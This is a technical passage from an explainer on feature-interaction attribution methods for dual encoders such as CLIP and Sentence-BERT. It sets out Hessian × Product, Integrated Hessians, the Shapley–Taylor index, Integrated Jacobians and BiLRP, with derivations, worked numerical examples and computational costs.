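Eberle and colleagues turn the cross-input block into an attribution by multiplying each entry by the values of its two features. They call the method Hessian × Product and derive it for Siamese encoders, though the derivation works equally well with two different encoders. It requires positive homogeneity, the scaling property that ReLU networks without bias terms have. For any positive number t,

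g(ta) = t · g(a)

Eberle and colleagues take a Taylor expansion of the score around the point (εa, εb), where ε is almost zero. In a ReLU network, the terms behave as follows:

1. The constant term is f(εa, εb) = ε² f(a, b), which vanishes as ε shrinks.
2. The first-order terms for a contain the factor h(εb) = ε h(b), so they vanish too. The same goes for b.
3. The within-input second-order terms are zero because both encoders are piecewise linear.
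4. The cross-input terms survive. A positively homogeneous function has the same slopes all along the line from zero to the input, so the Jacobians near zero equal the Jacobians at a and b.

Shrinking an input towards zero doesn't switch any ReLU unit on or off when there are no biases, so the expansion has no higher-order terms either. The result is an exact decomposition of the score:

f(a, b) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ · ∂²f/∂aᵢ∂bⱼ

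A pair gets a large score only if both features are present and the model reacts to them jointly. Replacing the second derivative by the product of Jacobians gives a form that is much easier to compute:

HPᵢⱼ = Σₖ (aᵢ · ∂gₖ/∂aᵢ)(bⱼ · ∂hₖ/∂bⱼ)

Each bracket is a gradient × input score for one component of an embedding. A program runs gradient × input on component k of both embeddings, multiplies every score from one embedding by every score from the other, and sums the resulting tables over all k. With 768 components, that takes 1,536 runs of gradient × input.

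The full table has an entry for every pair of features, which comes to about 236 million entries for two 20-token sentences with 768 numbers per token. But the program can add up each token's 768 scores before it multiplies the two sides, so it only has to store a 20 × 20 table for the final result.

Hessian × Product can still be computed when an encoder is not positively homogeneous, but its scores may no longer add up to the model's output. For example, if g(x) = x + 1 and h(y) = y + 1, the output at x = y = 1 is 4, but Hessian × Product gives the single pair a score of 1. That equals the interaction with zero references, but it leaves out the other 3 points of the output.

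Cosine scoring causes a more serious failure. If g is positively homogeneous, scaling a changes only the length of g(a), which does not affect the cosine. The Hessian × Product scores therefore sum to zero, as gradient × embedding scores do, however similar the inputs are. A simple fix is to compute the pair scores for the plain dot product and divide each one by ‖g(a)‖ ‖h(b)‖.

Eberle and colleagues treat Hessian × Product as a baseline to improve on, because it has the same weaknesses as gradient × input. In deep networks, each added layer makes the gradient larger, more erratic and less informative, an effect called shattering. Their method, BiLRP, replaces the plain gradients with relevance propagation and includes Hessian × Product as a special case.

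### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, a method from Janizek and colleagues, averages second derivatives along a path instead of relying on the derivatives at one point. It works on any network F with suitable second derivatives. To apply it to a dual encoder, one joins the features of both inputs into a single list x, with a joint reference r.

This method applies integrated gradients to itself. The attribution IGᵢ(x) of feature i is a function of the input, so integrated gradients can explain it too. Attributing IGᵢ to feature j gives a pair score Γᵢⱼ, which measures how much feature j contributed to the importance of feature i.

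The formula follows in two steps. Differentiating IGᵢ with respect to xⱼ turns the first derivative inside its integral into a second derivative. It also adds a factor α, because a small change in xⱼ moves the point at fraction α of the path by only α times as much. Integrating the result along a second path, with fraction β, shortens the distance xᵢ − rᵢ by a factor β and moves the evaluation point to fraction αβ of the way from the reference. For two different features, this gives

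Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F(r + αβ(x − r))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

When i = j, the distance xᵢ − rᵢ in front of the integral also depends on the feature, so the product rule adds a first-order term:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂F(r + αβ(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα dβ + (xᵢ − rᵢ)² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F(r + αβ(x − r))/∂xᵢ² dα dβ

A program replaces the integrals with sums over sampled points. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were enough for their problems, and about 50 often sufficed. They average the scores over many references drawn from the training data when no single reference seems natural.

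Several properties carry over from integrated gradients:

- All the scores, self-terms included, add up to F(x) − F(r).
- The scores in row i add up to IGᵢ(x), so the table refines the first-order attribution without contradicting it.
- Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ if the second derivatives are continuous.
- If a feature interacts with no other, its self-term equals its integrated-gradients score.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
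- The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.

The repeated attribution in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* gives the same pair scores and extends directly to groups of three or more features. The paper tests this by fitting a statistical model to 500 noisy samples of the function 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈, with eight random features as inputs. The fitted model's pair scores match the interactions in the formula, and a third round of attribution recovers the products of three features.

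ReLU networks need an extra step, because their second derivatives vanish almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU in the trained network with a smooth curve called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

Here β sets the sharpness of the bend and is unrelated to the path fraction above. The network needs no retraining. A larger β brings the curve closer to ReLU but requires more computation. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of sample points that grows with the square of β.

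Torop and colleagues object that this method smooths each neuron separately, so it gives only coarse control over the combined effect. They trained a small ReLU network on two features whose interaction strength was 5, 3, 12 or −10, depending on the quadrant. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, a fair estimate should be the average of the four, 2.5. The SoftPlus network gave that value only within a narrow range of β. SmoothHess, which adds random noise to the input and averages the network's output, stayed near 2.5 at all but the lowest noise levels.

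A dual encoder with ReLU encoders doesn't need SoftPlus for its cross-input pairs, because ReLU doesn't make that block of second derivatives zero. Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus may even create main effects, because a bias-free encoder that mapped the zero input to a zero embedding may no longer do so. At zero, ReLU outputs 0 but SoftPlus outputs (log 2)/β, which is about 0.07 when β = 10.

### How Integrated Hessians splits a product

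The scores that Integrated Hessians gives to a simple product are surprising. Take F = x₁x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1, with references at 0. Integrated gradients gives each feature half the product, x₁x₂/2. Applying it again halves each share once more, so every cell of the table gets ¼:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ¼ | ¼ |
| x₂ | ¼ | ¼ |

The two orderings of the pair together get ½, and the self-terms get the other ½. Janizek and colleagues interpret a self-term as the feature's main effect, but neither feature has a main effect here, because F is 0 whenever either feature is at its reference. The mixed difference assigns the whole output of 1 to the interaction.

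Lundstrom and Razaviyayn identify this as a flaw. They propose a rule, the baseline test for interactions, under which a pure interaction between two features should give no score to either feature alone. Integrated Hessians breaks it. For a product of powers, they show that the pair's share depends on the exponents m₁ and m₂:

share of the pair = 2m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)²

share of x₁ alone = m₁² / (m₁ + m₂)²

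For x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, the pair gets about 2% of the output and x₁ alone gets about 98%, even though x₁ contributes nothing without x₂.

For a positively homogeneous dual encoder with zero references, Integrated Hessians reduces the score of every cross-input pair by the same factor. The cross-input second derivatives are constant along the path, so the integral only multiplies them by the average of αβ, which is ¼. Each cross-input pair therefore gets ¼ of its Hessian × Product score in each order, or half in total. Eberle and colleagues describe Hessian × Product as a reduction of Integrated Hessians for such models, and the two methods rank the cross-input pairs identically. They differ in how much of the total score they attribute to these pairs, since Integrated Hessians attributes half of it to features or pairs within one input.

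With other encoders, the ranking can change too. Suppose the first encoder computes g(a) = (a₁³, a₂), the second leaves its input unchanged, and all four features equal 1. The score is a₁³b₁ + a₂b₂ = 2, and each match contributes exactly 1. Integrated Hessians gives 3/8 to the pair of a₁ and b₁ but 1/2 to the pair of a₂ and b₂. A reader would conclude that the second match was stronger, even though the only difference is that the encoder cubes a₁.

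In the XOR example with both features on, the main effects are 1 and 1 and the interaction is −2. Integrated Hessians gives self-terms of ½ each and an interaction of −1, which has the correct sign but half the correct magnitude.

The split is less strange if Γᵢⱼ is read as the effect of feature j on the importance of feature i. The importance of x₁ in the product is x₁x₂/2, which depends on x₁ as well as x₂. The problem is calling the self-terms main effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version that uses mixed differences to give single features and pairs their pure effects directly, and applies Integrated Hessians only to what remains. This version gives the product x₁x₂ entirely to the pair.

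*H-Sets* (2026), which explains image classifiers, uses second derivatives to find interacting features but not to score them. It detects interacting pairs with the Hessian, merges them into larger groups that follow the outlines of objects in the picture, and scores each group with an extension of a separate attribution method.

### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, build the baseline test into the definition of their index. It treats each feature as either present or absent and needs no derivatives. At order 2, the version for pairs, a single feature gets the amount it adds when every other feature is absent:

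F({i}) − F(∅)

Here F({i}) is the output with only feature i present, and F(∅) is the output at the reference. For a pair, one puts all the features in a random order and collects the set T of those that come before both i and j. The mixed difference of the pair, with the features in T present, is

F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T)

The pair's score is the average of this quantity over all orders. For F = x₁x₂, the set T is always empty and the mixed difference is 1, so the pair gets 1 and each feature alone gets 0. For (a + 1)(b + 1), each feature gets 1 and so does the pair, which matches the table at the start of the section. In a bilinear dual encoder with zero references, the index for each cross-input pair equals its entry in the attribution matrix, aᵢMᵢⱼbⱼ.

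Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the Shapley-Taylor interaction index is the only index that satisfies five conditions. First, the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores for each function. Second, if a feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, every interaction score that includes it is zero. Third, renaming the features doesn't change their scores. Fourth, the scores satisfy completeness. Fifth, a pure interaction among several features contributes to the score of a smaller group within it only if that group is of the largest size the index reports.

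Unlike the older Shapley interaction index, this index satisfies completeness. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the older index is the only one that satisfies a different set of conditions, but its scores need not add up to the output once it includes pairs. For x₁x₂ with an output of 1, it assigns 1 to the pair and the Shapley value of ½ to each single feature, for a total of 2. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the lack of completeness can exaggerate interactions or give them what looks like the wrong sign.

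The exact Shapley–Taylor index needs the model's output for every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling random orders of the features instead. In their experiments, they first picked out features with large first-order attributions and computed the index only on those. This shortcut is risky for a dual encoder because it can drop a word whose matches and mismatches cancel, and the word's pairs are then never examined.

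The index also has to put interactions of three or more features somewhere. Suppose a caption contains "hot" and "dog", a picture shows a sausage in a bun, and the model scores the combination as F = a₁a₂b₁, with all three features equal to 1:

| Share of the score | Integrated Hessians | Shapley–Taylor, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "hot" and the sausage | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| "dog" and the sausage | 2/9 | 1/3 |
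| "hot" and "dog" | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Each feature alone | 1/9 | 0 |

Both methods give part of the score to "hot" and "dog" as a pair, even though the two words contribute nothing without the picture. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best, because different sets of reasonable conditions lead to different methods. They suggest using indices like Shapley–Taylor to find strong interactions of one chosen size, and recursive methods like Integrated Hessians to give weight to interactions of every size up to a limit.

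An attribution method for a dual encoder can also start from the mixed difference of the two whole inputs. In the "hot dog" example, this difference equals 1, the full score, because neither the caption nor the picture adds anything without the other. A method that divides only this difference, and only among pairs with one feature from each input, would give nothing to "hot" and "dog" as a pair. Integrated Jacobians divide it this way using a path integral.

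## Integrated Jacobians: extending integrated gradients to two inputs

Integrated gradients rewrites the difference F(x) − F(r) as an integral of slopes along a path. Möller and colleagues do the same with the mixed difference of two whole inputs, which gives a score for every pair of features, one from each input. These scores add up to the mixed difference.

### The derivation

The four terms of the mixed difference fall into two groups:

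[f(a, b) − f(r_a, b)] − [f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, r_b)]

Both groups are values of one function, D(y) = f(a, y) − f(r_a, y), first at y = b and then at y = r_b. The change in a function between two points equals the integral of its derivatives along a path that joins them. Integrating from r_b to b therefore gives

D(b) − D(r_b) = Σⱼ ∫ ∂D(y)/∂yⱼ dyⱼ

D(y) is itself the change in f as the first input goes from r_a to a, so it is an integral too. Substituting that integral gives a double integral of the cross-input second derivatives:

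Σᵢⱼ ∫∫ ∂²f(x, y)/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ dxᵢ dyⱼ

The next step uses the form of the dual encoder, f(x, y) = Σₖ gₖ(x) hₖ(y). Since gₖ does not depend on y and hₖ does not depend on x, each second derivative is a sum of products of first derivatives. The double integral then splits into single ones:

Σᵢⱼ Σₖ (∫ ∂gₖ(x)/∂xᵢ dxᵢ) (∫ ∂hₖ(y)/∂yⱼ dyⱼ)

Möller and colleagues choose straight lines for the two paths, as in integrated gradients:

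x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a)

y(β) = r_b + β(b − r_b)

As α goes from 0 to 1, feature i moves at the constant speed (a − r_a)ᵢ, which can come out of the integral. What stays inside is the encoder's Jacobian, averaged along the line. Möller and colleagues call this average the integrated Jacobian:

(J_a)ₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂gₖ(x(α))/∂xᵢ dα

J_b is the same average for the encoder h along the other line. Together they give the attribution matrix:

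Aᵢⱼ = (a − r_a)ᵢ (J_aᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − r_b)ⱼ

The product (a − r_a)ᵢ (J_a)ₖᵢ is the integrated-gradients score of feature i when the output to explain is embedding component k. Another way to write the matrix is therefore

Aᵢⱼ = Σₖ IGᵢ(gₖ) · IGⱼ(hₖ)

Hessian × Product has the same structure, with gradient × input in place of integrated gradients. Completeness is easy to check for integrated Jacobians. The integrated gradients for component k add up to gₖ(a) − gₖ(r_a) for the first input and hₖ(b) − hₖ(r_b) for the second, so the whole matrix adds up to the dot product of the two changes in embedding, which is the mixed difference.

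### Why the encoders have to be separate

The derivation works for any smooth model of two inputs up to the step that splits the double integral. In a cross-encoder, the effect of a word in the first text depends on the second text at every layer, so the second derivative does not separate into a part for x and a part for y. A program would have to compute second derivatives at every pair of points, one from each path, which is 2,500 pairs with 50 points on each path. A dual encoder needs Jacobians at only 100 points, because multiplying the two averaged Jacobians covers every pair.

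In a cross-encoder with ReLU units, integrating along paths would not recover the interactions that the plain Hessian misses. For example, the network F(x, y) = max(0, x + y − 1) has a mixed difference of 1 at x = y = 1 with references at 0, because its output is 0 unless both inputs are present. But its second derivative is 0 everywhere except on the line x + y = 1, where it does not exist, so sampling it along the paths would find no interaction.

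### An encoder that squares its input

Take g(x) = x² and h(y) = y, with a = 3, b = 2 and both references at 0. The score is 9 × 2 = 18. Both references have zero embeddings, so the mixed difference is also 18.

Along the path from 0 to 3, the slope of g rises steadily from 0 to 6, and its average is 3. The slope of h is 1 throughout. The only pair of features therefore gets

A = 3 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 18

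Hessian × Product uses the slope of g at the input, which is 6, and assigns the pair an attribution of 3 × 6 × 1 × 2 = 36, twice the model's score.

In practice a program replaces each integral with an average over N points. The 2025 version of the method, by Moeller and colleagues (the same first author under another spelling), places these points at α = 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. In the example, this makes the average slope 3(1 + 1/N) and the pair score 18(1 + 1/N):

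| Points N | Average slope of g | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 27 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 19.8 |
| 50 | 3.06 | 18.36 |
| 1,000 | 3.003 | 18.018 |

With one point, the program evaluates the slope only at the input itself, so the result is the same as Hessian × Product.

Moeller and colleagues use this reduction to place an earlier method, Interaction-CAM, which Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis proposed in 2023. It extends Grad-CAM, a popular way to explain image classifiers that multiplies the values in a deep layer by their gradients and adds up the results at each position in the image. With N = 1 and both references set to zero, the attribution matrix becomes

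Aᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢ · ∂gₖ/∂aᵢ · ∂hₖ/∂bⱼ · bⱼ

where a and b now stand for hidden representations inside the two encoders. Moeller and colleagues show that this is Interaction-CAM. The formula is also Hessian × Product applied to a hidden layer, so researchers arrived at the same calculation from two directions.

Moeller and colleagues call N = 1 "the worst possible approximation" to the integrated Jacobians. One point is very few for most networks, but it is enough for a bias-free ReLU encoder with a zero reference, because its slopes do not change along the path. The position of the point also matters. If the program had taken its single point from the middle of the path, where the slope of g is 3, it would have returned exactly 18.

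### What a pair score contains

For the bilinear model, the integrated Jacobians are the weight matrices W and V. With references at zero, Aᵢⱼ is aᵢMᵢⱼbⱼ, the true entry of the attribution matrix. The method therefore distinguishes the model that matches "dog" with the dog from the one that matches it with the frisbee.

Integrated Jacobians also avoid the uneven shares that Integrated Hessians gives. In the model a₁³b₁ + a₂b₂, with all features equal to 1, Integrated Hessians gave the first match 3/8 and the second 1/2. Integrated Jacobians give each of them 1. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as based on Integrated Hessians. Both methods integrate second derivatives, but Integrated Hessians moves the two inputs together along one path, whereas integrated Jacobians move each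 input independently, and only the independent paths cover exactly the mixed difference.

The sum of row i of the matrix equals the integrated-gradients score of feature i with b held fixed, minus its score with r_b in place of b. If the reference r_b has a zero embedding, the second score is 0, so the row sums are the ordinary first-order map for b. The pair scores in row i then divide the score of feature i among the features of b.

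Some changes to the embedding space, such as applying the same rotation to both sides, leave all of a dual encoder's scores the same. These changes also cancel in J_aᵀJ_b, so they don't affect the attributions.

Interactions inside one input are a blind spot. In the "hot dog" example, with the score a₁a₂b₁, the embedding of the caption is a₁a₂, and integrated gradients splits it equally between the two words. "Hot" with the sausage gets ½, and so does "dog" with the sausage. Now consider a different model, whose score is

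½a₁b₁ + ½a₂b₁

In the second model, the two words contribute separately, but the attribution matrix is the same as the first model's. Deleting "hot" would reduce the first model's score to zero but only halve the second's. Scores for cross-input pairs cannot show this difference, just as scores for single features could not show which word matched which region. To detect it, a user has to compute interactions among three features or delete words in groups. Baniecki and colleagues note that the method covers only interactions between image and text.

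### Computing the matrix

The features in a transformer are the numbers in its token or patch vectors, and the method can start from the input layer or from any hidden layer. A program goes through these steps for each encoder:

1. Run the input and its reference through the encoder as far as the chosen layer, and store the vectors found there.
2. Place N points on the straight line between the two sets of vectors.
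3. Run the rest of the encoder on each point to get an embedding.
4. Backpropagate from each of the K embedding components to the chosen layer. Each backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian.
5. Average the N Jacobians, multiply each entry by the distance its feature has moved, and add up the results for each token or patch.

The result for each input is a table with K rows and one column per token. Multiplying the transpose of one input's table by the other's gives the final matrix, which has one entry for each pair of tokens, or for each pair of a token and an image patch.

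The backward passes take most of the time. With N = 50 and K = 768, each encoder needs 50 forward passes and 38,400 backward passes, 50 times as many as Hessian × Product needs. The points on the path are independent, so a GPU can process them in batches. Möller and colleagues count N/B forward and backward passes for batches of B points, but an ordinary backward pass covers only one embedding component, so the program has to repeat it K times. Starting from a deeper layer shortens every pass.

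Forward-mode differentiation would need fewer passes for short texts. Each pass takes a direction in the input and computes how fast all K components change along it. If the direction changes only one token, the pass gives that token's entire column in the table, so a sentence of 20 tokens needs 20 passes per point instead of 768.

The final matrix takes little memory if the program first adds up the numbers for each token or patch, as with Hessian × Product. The Jacobian is much larger, with about 11.8 million entries for a sentence of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each and 768 embedding components. Keeping a running average avoids storing all 50 Jacobians at once, which would take 50 times as much memory.

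The table for a document doesn't depend on the query. A search system that explains many matches with the same document can therefore compute the table once and reuse it, as it does with the document's embedding.

The method needs no changes to the model's code. Moeller and colleagues use a hook, a standard PyTorch feature that lets a program replace hidden values during a forward pass. Applying the method to another architecture requires writing one new hook.

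### Making the scores add up to the model's output

The pair scores always add up to the mixed difference, apart from numerical error. Users usually want them to add up to the score itself, and the three versions of the method handle this differently.

In the 2023 version, Möller and colleagues changed the model by shifting all embeddings so that the reference, a row of padding tokens as long as the input sentence, had an embedding of zero. A zero vector can't be scaled to length one, so they had to replace the cosine with the dot product. They then fine-tuned each model for five rounds on a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings.

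These changes make the models less accurate. The best adjusted model, built on the sentence encoder S-MPNet, reached a rank correlation of 85.9 with the human ratings, compared with 87.6 for the unadjusted version. For RoBERTa, a language model not previously trained on sentence similarity, the correlation fell from 86.1 to 77.7.

Both S-MPNet figures use the cosine of the embeddings, but the pair scores add up to the dot product. The adjusted S-MPNet reached only 82.6 when measured by dot product. As with Hessian × Product, the fix is to divide every pair score by the lengths of the two shifted embeddings. This gives exact attributions for the cosine and reduces the loss from 5 points to 1.7.

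A more serious drawback is that the attributions explain the fine-tuned model, not the original. The two might give similar scores for different reasons, so someone who wants to know why a search engine returned a certain passage needs an explanation of the encoder it was using at the time.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó addressed this problem in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024) by applying the formula directly to existing sentence encoders, which gives up the guarantee that the pair scores add up to the output. The approximate attributions often agreed with the exact ones when both were computed at deep layers. This supports using the approximation near the output but leaves more doubt about attributions to the input words. The cosine-based models that the team fine-tuned for exact attributions performed about as well as standard models.

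The 2025 version extends the approximation to any differentiable dual encoder, including those with different encoders for the two inputs. For CLIP, Moeller and colleagues use a black image and a fixed-length sequence of padding tokens as references, and assume that the three terms containing a reference are close to zero.

In the squaring encoder example, the assumption fails if r_a is 1 instead of 0, because the reference then scores 1 × 2 = 2 against b. The mixed difference falls to 18 − 2 = 16, and the pair scores add up to 16. The remaining 2 points are a main effect of b.

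Main effects need not stay unexplained. They have first-order attributions, and the integrated Jacobians already contain everything needed to compute them. The share of feature j in the main effect of b is

Σₖ gₖ(r_a) · (b − r_b)ⱼ (J_b)ₖⱼ

In the example, this gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, the missing amount. The same formula with the roles of a and b swapped gives the shares for the main effect of a. Adding these shares and the constant f(r_a, r_b) to the pair scores accounts exactly for the unmodified model's output and requires no further passes through the network.

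Reporting these terms matters most when both inputs go through the same encoder. Moeller and colleagues also compare pairs of images, using CLIP's image encoder for both. Both references are then the same black image, whose cosine similarity with itself is 1, so the assumption fails. The pair scores for two photographs may still show which regions match, but there is no reason to expect them to add up to the similarity.

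### Which layer to explain

With the exact version, anyone can measure the numerical error by comparing the sum of the pair scores with the model's output. Möller and colleagues did this for several layers. S-MPNet and the RoBERTa model both have 12 layers, but they behaved very differently:

| Model | Starting layer | Points N | Mean error ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 9 | 50 | 0.005 ± 0.005 |
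| S-MPNet | 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| S-MPNet | shallower than 7 | 2,500 | not yet converging |
| RoBERTa | input | 2,500 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

A smaller distilled version of RoBERTa converged quickly at every layer. The number of points needed therefore depends on the model, and a user has to check it each time. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough for integrated gradients, so the shallow layers of S-MPNet are unusually difficult. A likely reason is gradient shattering, which worsens with the number of layers between the path and the embedding.

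Möller and colleagues stress that the error must vanish as N grows, so more computing power would solve the problem. Their conclusion that the attributions are "provably correct" goes further than the mathematics, which proves only that the total is correct. Individual entries can still be wrong, because errors in different entries can cancel. Even with perfect integration, the entries depend on the reference and on the straight path, and other choices would distribute the same total differently. In 2025 Moeller and colleagues wrote more cautiously that users should not regard the attributions as guaranteed to be robust and faithful, and cited recent proofs that attribution methods have fundamental limits.

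Most applications start from a deep layer, where 50 points are enough. For CLIP, Moeller and colleagues use the second-to-last hidden representation of each encoder, because going back to the inputs would take a great deal of computation.

The drawback is that each deep vector combines information from several words. By layer 9, the vector at the position of "dog" in "hot dog" has passed through nine rounds of attention and may already represent a sausage. A high score between that position and a sausage in the picture would then include the contribution of "hot". Möller and colleagues argue that hidden vectors still correspond to their tokens, or to the tokens' contexts, partly because language models learn in pre-training to predict the word at each position. Still, each row label in the matrix is best read as marking a position in the sentence.

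The choice of layer can change the answer as well as its precision. Across 1,000 pairs of test sentences, 38% of S-MPNet's pair scores were negative at layer 11, while 95% were positive at the output. In one example, the word "poorly", which reverses the meaning of its sentence, lowered the similarity at layers 7 and 11 but not at the output.

The output layer is a special case that needs no integration. Models like Sentence-BERT average the final token vectors to get the embedding. An average is linear, so the Jacobian is the same everywhere on the path and one point suffices. Writing uₛ and vₜ for the final vectors of token s in one sentence and token t in the other, each measured from its reference, and Sₐ and S_b for the numbers of tokens, the pair score is

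Aₛₜ = uₛᵀvₜ / (Sₐ S_b)

This compares only the final token vectors, so it doesn't explain how the network produced them, including how "poorly" affected the other words. Starting from an earlier layer explains more of the network's processing but makes the integral harder to compute.

In transformer-based versions of CLIP, the image embedding comes from the class token. The patch vectors after the last layer have no influence on the embedding, so an attribution that started there would assign everything to the class token. One layer earlier, the patches can still affect the embedding through attention, but the class token's own vector already contains information from the whole image. A map with one cell per patch omits the class token's share, so its total can differ from the mixed difference even when the integration is accurate.

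Even an accurate matrix can be hard to read. Opitz and colleagues, whose toolkit XPLAINSIM makes the method available for multilingual and retrieval encoders, found that the raw matrices tend to be "relatively flat", with no large entries that stand out. They offer two ways to reduce a matrix to a list of links between words. MaxAlign links two tokens only if each is the other's highest-scoring partner. FlowAlign treats the task as a transport problem in which each token has a weight of 1 to move to the other sentence, preferably along routes between high-scoring pairs. It then keeps the routes that carry more than a threshold weight, 0.029 by default.

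The demonstration of FlowAlign pairs the sentence "The dog runs after the kitten in the yard" with a German counterpart. The encoder gives the pair a cosine of 0.82, and the links join "dog" with "Hund" and "kitten" with "Katze". The links are easier to read than the raw scores, but they no longer add up to the similarity. They also hide mismatches, because a word pair that lowered the score and one that had no effect both appear as unlinked.

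## BiLRP: passing relevance back through both encoders

Integrated Jacobians deal with erratic gradients by averaging them over many points on a path. BiLRP, from Eberle and colleagues, uses only one point, the input itself, and changes how each layer passes relevance back. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from single neurons to pairs of neurons, one from each encoder.

### How LRP divides relevance

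LRP starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the score. Suppose neuron k computes max(0, z_k), where

z_k = Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the layer below, and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to k. Neuron j contributes aⱼwⱼₖ to the sum, so LRP gives it the same fraction of k's relevance:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼ wⱼₖ / z_k) · Rₖ

The sum runs over all the neurons that j feeds. A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest of several activations, so all the relevance goes to the neuron that produced it. This basic version is LRP-0. A variant, LRP-ε, adds a small number to the denominator to keep the fractions from becoming very large when z_k is close to zero.

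The fractions for each neuron k add up to 1, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer unless the network has biases. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual convention, which treats a bias as an extra neuron with an activation of 1. The bias absorbs its share of the relevance, so that share never reaches the input.

In a linear network, each feature's relevance equals the amount by which the output would fall without that feature (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*). In deep non-linear networks, LRP-0 suffers from noise, as gradient × input does.

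### The parameter γ

Much of the noise comes from large positive and negative contributions that cancel inside a neuron. The LRP-γ rule reduces it by enlarging the positive weights:

ρ(w) = w + γ · max(0, w)

The rule then uses ρ(w) in place of w, both in the numerator and in the sum below it. Take a neuron with relevance 1 whose two inputs have activations (1, 1) and weights (2, −1):

| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 |
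|---|---|---|
| Modified weights | 2 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| Their sum | 1 | 2 |
| Shares of the relevance | 2 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

The shares add up to 1 in both columns, but their absolute values add up to 3 at γ = 0 and 2 at γ = 0.5. Over ten such layers, the sum of absolute values could compound to as much as 3¹⁰ = 59,049 at γ = 0, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 at γ = 0.5. As γ increases further, the shares approach 1 and 0.

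A positive γ reduces noise over many layers but makes each layer's split less accurate. In the example, removing the second input would raise the neuron's output from 1 to 2, so that input's contribution is −1, and γ = 0.5 halves it.

Eberle and colleagues justify the rule with deep Taylor decomposition, which expands each neuron's relevance around a nearby point where the neuron just switches off. Shrinking the activations until their weighted sum reaches zero gives this point. With γ = 0, all activations shrink at the same rate, and the neuron in the example switches off at (0, 0). With γ = 0.5, the activation with a positive weight shrinks 1.5 times as fast as the other, and the neuron switches off at (0.25, 0.5). The first activation has changed by 0.75 and the second by 0.5. Multiplying these changes by the weights gives the shares in the table, 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5.

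BiLRP therefore doesn't need a reference input, such as a black image or a row of padding tokens. Each neuron has its own reference point, and the user chooses γ instead.

### The rule for pairs

In BiLRP, relevance belongs to pairs of neurons. Let k be a neuron in the first encoder and k′ a neuron in the same layer of the second. The relevance of this pair passes to pairs (j, j′) in the layer below:

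Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ [aⱼ aⱼ′ ρ(wⱼₖ) ρ(wⱼ′ₖ′) / Σⱼⱼ′ aⱼ aⱼ′ ρ(wⱼₖ) ρ(wⱼ′ₖ′)] · Rₖₖ′

A pair gets relevance only if both of its neurons are active and they feed a pair above that is itself relevant. If both encoders contain the neuron from the example and the pair above has a relevance of 1, the four pairs below receive these shares:

| Pair of weights | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2.25 |
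| 2 and −1 | −2 | −0.75 |
| −1 and 2 | −2 | −0.75 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Each column adds up to 1. In the last row, two neurons that both lower the score receive a positive score as a pair, because the product of their negative contributions is positive. This can confuse a reader who assumes that every positive entry is a match. Raising γ to 0.5 reduces the last row's entry from 1 to 0.25.

### Why ordinary LRP passes are enough

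Applying the pairwise rule directly would take far too much computation. For an image of 128 × 128 pixels, the first layer of VGG-16, the image network in Eberle and colleagues' main experiments, has about a million neurons and therefore about a trillion pairs.

Fortunately, the fraction in the rule is a product of two ordinary LRP fractions, one for each encoder. Write sⱼₖ for the share that neuron j receives from neuron k. The rule becomes

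Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ sⱼₖ sⱼ′ₖ′ Rₖₖ′

At the top of the network, the score is the sum of the products gₘ(a)hₘ(b), so only pairs of matching embedding components have any relevance. Each component m therefore starts as a product of one number from each encoder. Suppose the relevance in some layer has the form Σₘ Rₖₘ Rₖ′ₘ. Substituting this into the rule gives

Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₘ (Σₖ sⱼₖ Rₖₘ)(Σₖ′ sⱼ′ₖ′ Rₖ′ₘ)

Each bracket is one step of ordinary LRP, and the result has the same form as before. The argument repeats in every layer down to the input:

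BiLRP(a, b) = Σₘ LRP(gₘ, a) ⊗ LRP(hₘ, b)

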